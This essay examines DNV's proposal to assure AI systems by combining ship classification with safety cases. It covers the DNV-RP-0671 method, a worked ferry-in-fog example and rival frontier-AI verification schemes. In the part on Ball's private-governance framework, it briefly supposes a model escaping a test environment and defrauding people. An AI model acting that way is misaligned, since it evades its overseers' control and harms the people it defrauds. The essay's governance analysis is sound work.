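# DNV's case for third-party assurance of AI and the ship-classification model of governance

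## How ship classification and safety cases work

DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, proposes that industry should trust an AI system with safety-critical work only if evidence supports structured claims about the system and an independent party has judged those claims. DNV began in 1864 as a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships, surveys ships against them and certifies those that comply. It later extended this work to other technologies, as it now proposes to do with AI. According to DNV's *Our history*, the company published the world's first pipeline rules in 1976, added wind energy in 1977 and started certifying medical devices in 1994.

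The proposal has two ancestors, ship classification and the safety case, and they grew up apart.

### Rules, surveys and the certificate

Each society first writes and publishes a rulebook. The rules cover the strength of the hull and the reliability of essential machinery, mainly propulsion, steering and power generation. They usually don't cover crew size and qualifications, engine power, handling or life-saving appliances. The rules are based on long experience of ships in service, supplemented by research, according to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members also agree on minimum requirements, which each society writes into its own rules and may tighten.

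To have a new ship classed, the owner or shipyard submits the plans to a classification society, which checks them against its rules. The society's inspectors, called surveyors, then visit the yard to check that the ship matches the plans. They also visit the factories that supply the steel, engines, generators and castings, and they join the sea trials. If everything passes, the society assigns class and issues a certificate. Societies have mostly stopped grading ships, so a ship is either in class or not, though an owner can apply for extra notations that show compliance with stricter voluntary standards.

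The certificate lasts five years, provided the ship keeps passing its surveys. Every year a surveyor gives the ship a general examination, which takes from several hours to a few days. A closer survey takes place around the midpoint. The renewal survey at the end can take weeks, usually with the ship out of the water for part of it, and may include measuring the steel with ultrasound to find out how much has corroded away. The surveys get more demanding as the ship ages.

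IACS acknowledges that a surveyor may board a ship only once in twelve months and cannot inspect the whole structure, so the survey is a sample that concentrates on the places where corrosion and fatigue tend to appear. For the rest of the year, the classification society depends on the owner to report damage.

When a surveyor finds a defect that affects class, the society sets a deadline for the repair and can suspend class if the owner misses it. Suspension is automatic when an annual survey is overdue. For example, a ship whose certificate has an anniversary date of 15 April can have its annual survey at any time from 16 January to 15 July, and its class is suspended if the survey hasn't happened by then. If class stays suspended for more than six months, the society withdraws it. The society informs the owner, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) and any underwriter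 who asks, and publishes the withdrawal on its website.

By issuing a certificate, the society attests only that the ship complies with the society's own rules. IACS says outright that this is no warranty of safety or seaworthiness, because the society has no control over how a crew runs the ship between surveys. Yet *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, a short IACS introduction for outsiders, credits societies with the experience to "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe". The disclaimer, which comes from a longer IACS paper, is more credible than that claim.

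### What gives the certificate its force

Classification matters because, in practice, an owner cannot ignore the loss of class. Smeele and Stevens, two law professors at Erasmus University Rotterdam, write in *Classification societies and the public interest* that it is entirely impossible to operate a vessel commercially without a class certificate. Insurers rely on class to judge a risk they have not inspected, and Barnes (2024) points out in *History lesson* that a ship without it may be uninsurable. Lenders who finance ships and charterers who hire them also rely on class.

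A class certificate gets a ship considered, but charterers want more before they hire it. Oil companies set up their own vetting systems, and IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* explains that vetting differs from classification because inspectors look at how well the crew performs and whether the ship suits a particular cargo or voyage.

SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, requires owners to have ships designed, built and maintained either to the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag state recognizes, or to national standards that provide an equivalent level of safety. Classification is therefore not strictly compulsory, although IACS omits the second option when it quotes the regulation in its comparison with vetting. But a state that chose that option would need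 its own engineers and inspectors, and many flag states lack the technical experience, the staff or the global coverage.

Flag states often delegate the statutory inspections required by international conventions to a classification society. One survey can then serve as both a private check against the society's rules and a public inspection on behalf of a government. In its public role, the society can usually also order repairs and withdraw the statutory certificate if the owner does nothing. When a society suspends or withdraws class, a decision it makes under a private contract, the flag state generally invalidates the ship's statutory certificates for construction and equipment.

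### From Lloyd's coffee house to Oslo

Insurers invented classification because they could not inspect every ship themselves. In 1760, underwriters and merchants at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to register ships, and it published its first register four years later. The University of Oxford case study *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* describes how the society graded a ship's hull with a letter and its equipment and rigging with a number, with A1 as the best rating. Only subscribers could see the register, and a member who showed it to an outsider faced a penalty. The society never sold insurance. Wright (2024), in *The Humber Outport*, a history of the society's work in the port of Hull, says people often confuse it with a separate insurance market because both took their name from the coffee house.

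Underwriters held almost every seat on the committee, and shipowners resented it. They had a stronger grievance from 1797, when the society adopted a system that let a ship built in London keep the first class for thirteen years but an identical ship from a northern port for only eight. Shipowners and merchants launched a rival register in 1799, and the two competed for over thirty years. The University of Oxford study concludes that competition made the registers less accurate, and readers who suspected both sides of grading ships for political reasons stopped trusting either. By 1833 the old register had fallen to 163 subscribers and the new one to 75. They merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, with a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. That year's register had 721 subscribers.

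The merger also marks a change in where the money came from. In the early days, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Technical staff of Lloyd’s Register*, the society charged nothing for surveys and paid a handful of retired sea captains and similar men out of subscriptions. From 1834 it charged for special surveys of damaged ships, and its surveyors in the quieter ports earned a percentage of survey fees on top of a small salary. The business gradually turned around. Shipowners became the main customers for surveys, and insurers, for whose benefit the whole thing had started, read the results. (Whether the party under inspection should be the one paying is a question that comes back with private verifiers for AI.)

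The new society knew that its grades would be reliable only if its surveyors were honest. It threatened to instantly dismiss any surveyor who pocketed a fee or gratuity, and it barred its full-time surveyors from owning shares in ships they inspected. It paid them £150 to £200 a year, when skilled workers in the city earned about £50. According to both the Oxford study and the Foundation, it also moved surveyors from port to port to keep them from growing too close to local shipbuilders.

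That last part looks doubtful. Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, found in the society's employment records that the vast majority of the surveyors it hired in the 1830s spent their entire surveying careers in their first port. Many were already local men. John Brunton, a Sunderland shipbuilder, became a surveyor there in 1834, a year after nearly going bankrupt. Staff records are better evidence than an institution's later account of its own policy, and they suggest that the impartial surveyor was more an ambition than a fact in 1834. The society kept working towards impartiality, and from 1840 a committee from London toured the ports to watch surveyors at work and examine their accounts.

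Governments came to rely on the private rules. In 1874 Lloyd's Register made a minimum freeboard compulsory. Freeboard is the height of the deck above the waterline, so a minimum limits how heavily an owner can load a ship. The owners of one steamer sued over the suspension of its class in 1878 and lost. The judge held that Lloyd's Register owed its chief duty to the public who relied on the classification. Parliament wrote the freeboard rule into law in 1890.

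DNV arose from the same needs. Norwegian marine insurers had adopted common rules for ship construction in the late 1850s, and in 1864 the country's mutual insurance clubs founded Det Norske Veritas to apply one set of rules and procedures everywhere. Norwegian shipping was outgrowing its local markets, and an underwriter in one town needed to trust an assessment from another. The version of *Our history* on DNV's Norwegian site quotes the original aim, "reliable and uniform classification and taxation of Norwegian ships", where "taxation" presumably means valuation.

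### The safety case

The other precedent is the safety case, which comes from British industrial safety law. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It is one kind of assurance case, an argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk by a specialist at the British safety consultancy Adelard, follows an international standard in defining assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved.

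A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose the operator of a gas platform claims that a fire on board will not keep drawing fuel from the pipeline. This is too broad to test all at once, so the argument divides it into smaller claims: detectors will sense the fire, the signal will reach the shutdown valve, and the valve will close in time. The operator supports each one with evidence, such as detector test records, an analysis of the wiring and timed closures of the valve. An assessor can then challenge any step, for example by asking whether the valve was timed at the temperature of a real fire. If it wasn't, the operator has shown only that the valve closes in time when cold.

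In the standard Stroud cites, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The operator's argument may be valid but unsound because one premise is false. In Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the method by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, those writing a safety case include such doubts in it as "defeaters", each with an argument for or against it.

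According to Stroud's history of the safety case, British workplace safety relied until the 1970s on a mass of detailed rules. Most were reactions to past events, and they could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal and let employers decide how to reach it. Employers then had to be able to show that what they had done was enough, which created the need for something like a safety case.

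In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea caught fire and 167 people died. After Lord Cullen's inquiry, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Most regulated sectors in Britain now use safety cases. Since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people in London, those responsible for higher-risk residential buildings have also had to maintain what is in effect a safety case.

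A weakness of safety cases is that the party with the most to gain usually writes them. Britain's nuclear industry partly addresses this for systems that contain complex software by splitting the justification into two legs. One covers how well the manufacturer built the product. The other consists of tests and analysis by people independent of the manufacturer. The same technique cannot count towards both legs.

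### Checking rules and judging arguments

A classification society works out why a hull plate needs a certain thickness when it writes the rule, so the surveyor doesn't have to repeat that reasoning. With a safety case, the operator does the reasoning afresh for one system in one setting, and the assessor has to decide whether it is sound.

Rules are relatively quick to check, and a certificate means much the same thing to a banker in Hamburg as to a charterer in Singapore. But passing an inspection shows little beyond what the inspector looked at. Stroud illustrates this with a car and its annual British roadworthiness test. The car passed in 2025 with nothing to note and passed again in 2026 with a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp unit. The second pass shows that the car met the standard on the day, but doesn't settle whether it is roadworthy.

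The deeper problem with rules is that they need a track record. In 1863 Lloyd's Register turned down a builder's request to class a steel-hulled ship because its surveyors thought steel was brittle and unreliable. Four years later it began classing steel ships as "experimental", and by 1888 they made up 90% of the ships it classed. With iron, it had let shipbuilders experiment first and then turned the techniques that worked into rules. This approach is sensible if society has time to wait and the failures along the way are survivable. Rules don't always take that long. In 1914 Lloyd's Register published rules for diesel engines after its surveyors had consulted engineers and specialists, when only 47 diesel ships existed, including those under construction.

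A safety case can be made for a system with no track record, but its reliability depends on the assessor. Whoever writes the case chooses the claims and evidence, and good writing can make a weak case look strong. An assessor who understands the system less well than the operator may not notice what is missing.

The two approaches overlap in practice. A safety case can cite compliance with a standard among its evidence. Shipping has also moved partway towards a goal-based approach. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, can set a broad safety goal and leave the classification societies to write the detailed rules. This is intended to let designers meet the goal in other ways that are equally safe.

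DNV's AI proposal combines ship classification with the safety case. An independent body, as in classification, would examine a safety case for the AI system. DNV has set out the method in a recommended practice, a guidance document that binds only those who adopt it by contract or rule.

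## DNV's argument and its method for assuring AI

DNV's argument starts from a problem its customers have. A company that builds an AI system to steer a ferry may be sure that it works, but the ferry operator, the port authority and the passengers can't check this. DNV (2023) called this the "trust gap" when it launched its guidance on industrial AI in October 2023. Its chief executive, Remi Eriksen, said customers were investing heavily in AI but often struggled to show the people who mattered that the results were trustworthy.

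Legislation alone doesn't close the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. In January 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Pedersen objected in *How to trust systems with AI inside* that it had no specific guidelines on how to demonstrate conformity in practice. The objection is fair, although Pedersen directed a research programme at DNV, which was about to publish its own guidelines.

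Assigning a duty by law may not prevent accidents if nobody knows how to carry it out. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) cites reports of 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 deaths. Laws made a steamboat's owner or captain responsible for its boiler, but neither knew how to stop it exploding. The accidents continued until engineers understood the causes, almost a century after the first explosion.

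DNV published its guidance ahead of the AI Act, which it called "imminent." According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the law still applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the 2026 amendments mostly gave Brussels more time. The delay makes DNV's guidance less urgent, but developers still have to work out what would count as proof.

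DNV proposes adapting methods that safety-critical industries already use. When it announced a position paper in March 2026, it quoted Christian Agrell, who runs its AI assurance programme, as saying that trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero" (DNV, 2026). The paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, covers the AI component, the system around it, the setting in which people use it, and governance. Agrell's claim is plausible, since engineers have long had to justify relying on equipment whose failures they couldn't fully predict. But the evidence is harder to produce for a neural network, because engineers can't calculate its response to an unfamiliar image as they can calculate the load on a beam.

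DNV's conventional certificate has to change for AI. It normally lasts three to five years, which suits machinery that wears out slowly. At the 2023 launch, DNV said that AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds, so each new data point could invalidate the certificate. This is an exaggeration for most systems, since a model usually stays fixed until its developer retrains it. But even monthly retraining would soon make a five-year certificate out of date. Annual surveys work for a classed ship because its hull design stays the same between them. An AI system's surroundings can also change while the model stays the same, for example when a ship starts calling at a port full of objects that were not in the model's training data. DNV therefore wants assurance to happen continuously, or at least as often as the system changes.

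### The recommended practice

DNV sets out its method in *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a 73-page recommended practice numbered DNV-RP-0671. The practice applies to AI-enabled systems, DNV's term for systems that contain or depend on at least one AI component. A component is a separate piece of software with its own job, such as recognizing boats in camera images.

Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of the practice, explains that the effects of a component's accuracy or bias become clear only in the context of the whole system. A detector that misses one boat in a hundred is harmless in a sightseeing app but dangerous in a ferry's navigation system. DNV also considers how much authority and autonomy the component has. It doesn't assume that more human oversight always reduces risk, because AI may do some tasks better or faster than a person.

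DNV's method follows six principles. Stakeholder focus means finding out who has an interest in the system, including bystanders, and what matters to them. Evidence-based argumentation means linking claims to evidence, as in a safety case. The systems approach means looking for behaviour that emerges only when components, people and surroundings interact. The risk-based approach concentrates effort where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest. Modularity splits the work into parts that different companies can handle. The lifecycle perspective means continuing assurance for as long as the system is in use.

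The work runs in a loop of four steps, which DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article for machine-learning engineers, sets out:

1. Define the assurance basis. The team describes the system, identifies stakeholders' interests and turns them into initial claims.
2. Plan the assurance activities. It chooses how to support each claim, given the risks and the gaps in its knowledge.
3. Substantiate the claims. It gathers evidence from tests, simulations and monitoring.
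4. Evaluate the risks. It asks whether the evidence justifies confidence in the claims and adapts the system if necessary.

Then it goes round again.

These steps don't specify how well an AI system must perform. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (a framework for the safe use and quality assurance of AI), Hafver (2025) explains that the practice sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the AI. A ship surveyor can look up how thick a plate has to be, but someone assuring a vision model has to work out the acceptance criterion for that model in that setting, which is the threshold that evidence must meet before an assessor accepts a claim.

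McGeorge and Glomsrud, both of DNV, accept that different teams could build different cases and that all of them could be acceptable. That is reasonable for one ferry with one operator, but it gives up the uniform meaning of a class certificate.

Although their employer, DNV, has written rules for ships since the nineteenth century, McGeorge and Glomsrud are also wary of fixed rules. Many industries use tables that prescribe how rigorous checks must be for a given level of danger. The two researchers reject such tables for fast-moving technology because the tables rest on past experience, and they warn that standards may come to represent "obsolete habits". They would have assessors judge directly whether each argument is strong enough.

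### Assurance in modules

DNV's researchers found that a single argument for a whole system can become unmanageable. When they tried to outline one for the safe navigation of an autonomous passenger ferry, it needed too many steps and too many dependencies between them. The companies that shared responsibility also didn't necessarily want to show each other all the details.

DNV's method divides the assurance case into modules using contract-based design, a method from software engineering. A contract is a pair, K = (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about everything outside a component and G is a guarantee about what the component will do. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. If any assumption is false, G is not guaranteed.

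*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) sets out contracts for the ferry's main components. The situational awareness component guarantees to supply the position, speed and heading of obstacles within an agreed accuracy. The navigation component assumes that it receives this information, and that whoever is responsible for the ferry has given it a valid route and a safe minimum distance. It guarantees to choose movements that keep the ferry in a safe state, and a positioning system guarantees to carry out those movements.

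Each link between components then needs its own argument. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) give each component its own module in the assurance case, and do the same for each link, which they call a refinement. The argument in a component's module runs from its assumptions to its guarantee. The argument in a link's module is that one component's guarantee is enough to satisfy the next one's assumptions.

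An assessor can challenge each module separately. For a component, the assessor asks whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions are true. For a link, the assessor asks whether one component could keep its guarantee while the assumption that depends on it is false. If every module withstands these challenges, the guarantee for the whole ferry follows. When something changes, the team can reuse any component module whose contract and component haven't changed.

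### A ship in fog

DNV illustrates assurance with a ship in fog. The main claim is that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. DNV supports it with two smaller claims, that the vision model handles reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions. DNV gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented. The arrangement of the modules follows the ferry contracts.

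Suppose a ferry is travelling through fog at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, and a small boat is coming straight at it at the same speed, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The navigation system needs 5 seconds to confirm the boat and choose a manoeuvre, and the ferry needs another 15 seconds to get clear. If, pessimistically, the gap keeps closing at the full rate for those 20 seconds, it shrinks by 200 metres. The ferry must also stay at least 50 metres from the boat, so the navigation system relies on the vision model to detect a small boat at 250 metres or more.

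In tests the model has a range of 300 metres, and the vision module guarantees that figure. The link holds with a margin of 50 metres. The developer then retrains the model to improve its performance at night, and its range in fog gets shorter.

| Module | What it has to show | If the range falls to 260 m | If the range falls to 220 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | It detects a small boat in fog at the guaranteed range | Reopens, with new tests | Reopens, with new tests |
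| Link from vision to navigation | The guaranteed range is at least 250 m | Reopens and holds | Reopens and fails |
| Navigation system | The ferry stays 50 m clear if the warning comes at 250 m | Stands | Stands, but its assumption is now false |
| Positioning system | It carries out the manoeuvre | Stands | Stands |
| Whole ferry | It navigates safely in fog | Stands once the new tests pass | Loses its support |

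If the warning comes at 260 metres, the developer only has to retest one component and check one inequality. If it comes at 220 metres, it is 30 metres too late. The evidence about the navigation system is still valid, because it only showed what happens when the warning comes at 250 metres. But the claim about the whole ferry is now unsupported, and the ferry shouldn't sail in fog until somebody fixes the 30-metre shortfall.

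McGeorge and Glomsrud describe two ways to do that. One is to fix the component, here by retraining the model until it reaches 250 metres again. The other is to relax the assumption by changing something elsewhere. Slowing the ferry to 3.5 metres per second would make a warning at 220 metres just enough, because the gap would close at 8.5 metres per second and shrink by 170 metres in 20 seconds. But this reopens more of the case, since the navigation system needs new evidence at the lower speed and whoever configures the ferry must now guarantee to set the limit. If different companies supply the parts, they have to negotiate who makes the change.

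A real guarantee would have to state how often the model detects a boat of a given size in fog of a given density. McGeorge and Glomsrud include this uncertainty in the guarantee and then use a model of the system to calculate how it affects the whole.

Changes that the contract doesn't cover are a more serious problem. Suppose retraining leaves the range at 300 metres but makes the model mistake wave crests for boats, so the ferry keeps braking unnecessarily. If the contract covers only range, comparing the ranges won't reveal the error. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that nobody can be sure the assumptions are complete without strong knowledge of the technology, which comes from assuring the system in full. Assuring a system in modules saves work once somebody understands how the parts affect each other, but that understanding is hard to get with AI.

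The published ferry work reports no test results, so it doesn't show how well the method performs. Glomsrud and colleagues derive the contracts and identify the evidence needed, but they leave open how to use a contract to decide which situations to simulate, how to score the results and whether the simulator is realistic enough.

### Updating the case with each release

Many machine-learning teams automate the training, release and monitoring of their models, a practice called machine learning operations (MLOps). DNV says engineers often write the assurance case late and maintain it by hand, so it falls behind the system it describes. AssuranceOps is DNV's name for connecting the case to the automated release process.

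The test results and monitoring data from each release become evidence in the case. Engineers use the claims and risks in the case to decide what to test and monitor. They revisit the case when the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence affects their confidence in a claim.

In the fog example, retraining the model would trigger new fog tests. The measured range would go into the vision module, and comparing it with 250 metres would expose the broken link before release. A series of near misses in service could reopen the same claim without any retraining. DNV expects customers to save the cost of recertifying the whole system, because they would reassess only the modules that a change affects.

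It is easy to automate the comparison of two numbers, but not the decision about whether test images resemble the fog in a particular harbour. McGeorge and Glomsrud think software could generate the skeleton of a modular case, but that the technical argument inside each module is harder to automate, though large language models might help. A team could therefore have a case with up-to-date data even though nobody has thought about the case for months. In its article, DNV doesn't assign anyone to review the case at each release or name any company that has used AssuranceOps.

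### Who judges the case

DNV sells independent assurance, but its recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, doesn't require an outside assessor. According to the practice's web page, any actor can use it, including an organization that develops, sells or operates the system. A developer can therefore apply the practice to its own product and decide for itself that the evidence is good enough.

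This is hard to reconcile with what DNV's own researchers write about objectivity. McGeorge and Glomsrud require an assurance case to be objective, and they list conflicts of interest and bias among the things that can undermine its objectivity. They add that DNV-RP-0671 has explicit requirements for objectivity, so a developer can't ignore it. But a developer that judges its own case still has the kind of conflict of interest they mean.

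In *Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, a talk at an event held by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Pedersen (2024) called independence "still crucial" but said it takes a slightly different form. Assurance would run while a system is being built and operated, instead of starting after it is built. That should catch problems earlier, though an assessor who has worked beside the builders for a year may find it harder to fail their system.

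In practice, an independent assessor is involved when a customer, insurer or regulator requires one, or when the developer hires one. MarineLink's *DNV, HD KSOE to Explore Software Defined Vessel Technologies* (2026) describes one such arrangement. DNV signed a memorandum of understanding with the Korean shipbuilder in September 2026 and intends to provide independent assurance of the shipbuilder's software platform throughout the vessel's life.

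The practice is also voluntary, and DNV's advertising somewhat oversells its legal value. DNV's web page calls it "invaluable in proving compliance with any laws or regulations", while Operations Engineer reports that the practice offers no legal advice to ensure compliance. DNV also points out that the practice appears in the British government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, but DSIT, the department that runs the portfolio, states there that inclusion is not an endorsement.

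DNV defines an AI-enabled system broadly enough to cover a customer-service chatbot, but its case for assurance is about industry. The March 2026 announcement concerns "safety critical industrial processes", and another DNV position paper, reported on by OE Digital, deals with energy networks. DNV cites its experience with ships and energy as a reason to trust its methods, but it does not propose ship classification as the model for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

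DNV does apply ship rules to autonomous vessels, separately from DNV-RP-0671. *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports that a kit for converting crewed vessels into uncrewed ones received approval in principle under these rules in November 2026. The assessment covered navigation, remote supervision and fault handling. It found the design feasible, with no significant technical barriers to building it. Ozberk cautions that the approval doesn't permit operating the kit on every vessel and mission.

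### Certifying the company instead of the system

DNV also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. DNV (2024) announced in December that the Dutch accreditation body RvA had accredited it to do so, and DNV named the IT services company Cognizant as its first customer to obtain an accredited certificate.

DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains what a company has to do before the external auditors arrive. The company defines which of its AI activities the management system covers, identifies the risks and puts controls in place, then carries out an internal audit and a management review. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*, from the rival certifier DEKRA, describes a certificate that lasts up to three years, with two surveillance audits during that time.

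This certification is closer in form to ship classification than DNV-RP-0671 is, because it has a published standard, an outside auditor and a certificate that expires. But the auditor examines the company's procedures, so a company could hold the certificate while its vision model detects boats 30 metres too late. DNV-RP-0671, by contrast, covers the AI-enabled system and expressly excludes the organization's management systems and work processes. A fixed term also makes more sense for the company than for the model, since a company doesn't rewrite its procedures every time it retrains the model.

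The ISO standard is also voluntary, but customers could make it mandatory in practice. In *Barbara Frencia* (2025), an interview with the International Chamber of Shipping, the head of DNV's certification business wondered whether major technology firms would require their suppliers to hold the certificate, making it a "ticket-to-trade". Suppliers would then need it for much the same reason shipowners need class.

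## Private verifiers for frontier AI: who should license, choose and pay them

Customers can require a small supplier to get an otherwise voluntary certificate, but they have much less power over the few companies that build frontier AI, so several proposals involve the government. In the best-known ones, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI developers against public safety goals. Under others, the government would run the most critical tests itself, or developers would have to buy insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also pays for misjudging it. The main dispute is whether a developer should be allowed to choose and pay its own inspector, as a shipowner does.

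### Licensed verifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses several private regulators and each AI company must pick one. Companies can compare regulators on cost and efficiency, and can switch between them. The main argument for this is that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that their rules soon go out of date. A private regulator can try new tests quickly, and it loses customers if its methods fall behind.

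Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on their paper but makes the scheme voluntary. A government commission licenses the private bodies. Each body publishes its own standards and audits its clients once a year. It certifies the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models. Ball argues that the law already treats other basic technologies this way, since the victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. A developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if one escapes from a test environment and defrauds people.

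Developers could all go to the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball proposes collective punishment. If a lax body certifies a developer whose model then does serious harm, the commission can revoke the body's license, and every other developer it certified loses its protection too. That gives developers a reason to avoid a body with a bad reputation, but only if they believe the commission would revoke the license. A commission might hesitate if one body certified most of the industry, because revocation would expose nearly every frontier developer to lawsuits at once. The history of shipping is also discouraging, since the rival registers that competed from 1799 became less accurate.

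Ball wrote the paper while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, turned the idea into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed verifiers compete to check them, and companies opt in. Fathom criticizes OpenAI's rival plan because developers would hire an auditor without a government license, and because the government would set only the method of the audit. The second criticism is strong, because if the government doesn't decide what counts as safe enough, the auditor and its client will have to, much as they do under DNV's recommended practice.

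Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more concerned with what an auditor can actually find out. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and a view of the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
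- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but it isn't yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

So a developer can deceive an auditor about something important and still pass an audit today. A shipowner can also mislead a surveyor, but the surveyor can at least measure the ship's steel.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, which is close to DNV's idea of continuous assurance. They would ban terms that let companies shop around for a favorable auditor, require cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Auditors have conflicts of interest too, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Some of Brundage's colleagues work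 for organizations that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company help fund AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage set up to promote such audits.

All these schemes resemble ship classification in structure, but none is a response to DNV. Ball likens private governance to bank supervision. Brundage and colleagues model their auditor of auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

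### Public inspectors for the most critical tests

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared who inspects in nine high-risk regimes, eight American and one European, none of which concerns ships. They found that public bodies are more involved where the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risk is uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. In civil aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

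Frontier AI looks more like aviation on all four counts. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially tests that let the tester see some or all of a model's internal workings. They would have private firms, under public oversight, do most of the governance and security audits and most of the tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and it can work with classified information about weapons.

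The study shows what governments do, which isn't necessarily what works. Stein and colleagues say they assume, without measuring it, that a regime is effective when its auditors suit its risks. Shipping would also have been an awkward tenth case. A tanker can ruin the coast of a country that had no say in the voyage, yet governments lacked the staff to inspect ships and left most of the work to private societies. Governments could have the same problem with AI, since Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to do the inspections.

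### Insurers with their own money at stake

Mandatory insurance is the proposal closest to early ship classification, which insurers ran. AI Frontiers objects that under most IVO schemes the developer would choose and pay its verifier, so the verifier's income might depend on not being too strict. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, under which an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own capital.

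An insurer may care more about safety than its customer does. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, gives the example of fire in a January 2026 essay for the Institute for Law and AI. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for doing so, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Earlier, Trout (2024) proposed that developers above a computing threshold pay the government a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout recommended basing the fee on the amount of computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. A fee based on that alone would not depend on how careful the developer is.

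CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. CSIS therefore recommends licensing IVOs, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) likewise expects independent verification to make an insurance market possible. On this view, insurance can't replace verifiers, because insurers need them first. But insurers could still hire the verifiers, as the underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house hired ship surveyors.

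Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters. An insurer with $1 billion of capital would lose all of it in either a $2 billion disaster or a $200 billion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one.

### What happens when the inspected party pays

The best evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomized trial there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left 240 factories under the existing system. For another 233, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for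 accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients for work may lie, and that the lying isn't inevitable. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It is also an imperfect guide to AI, because a second engineer can return to the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, while frontier AI has few such limits. And with only a few developers and qualified auditors, they would soon get to know each other even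 under random assignment. Central payment would be easier to copy. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, a pooled fund would select and pay AI assessors so that none depended on a single company.

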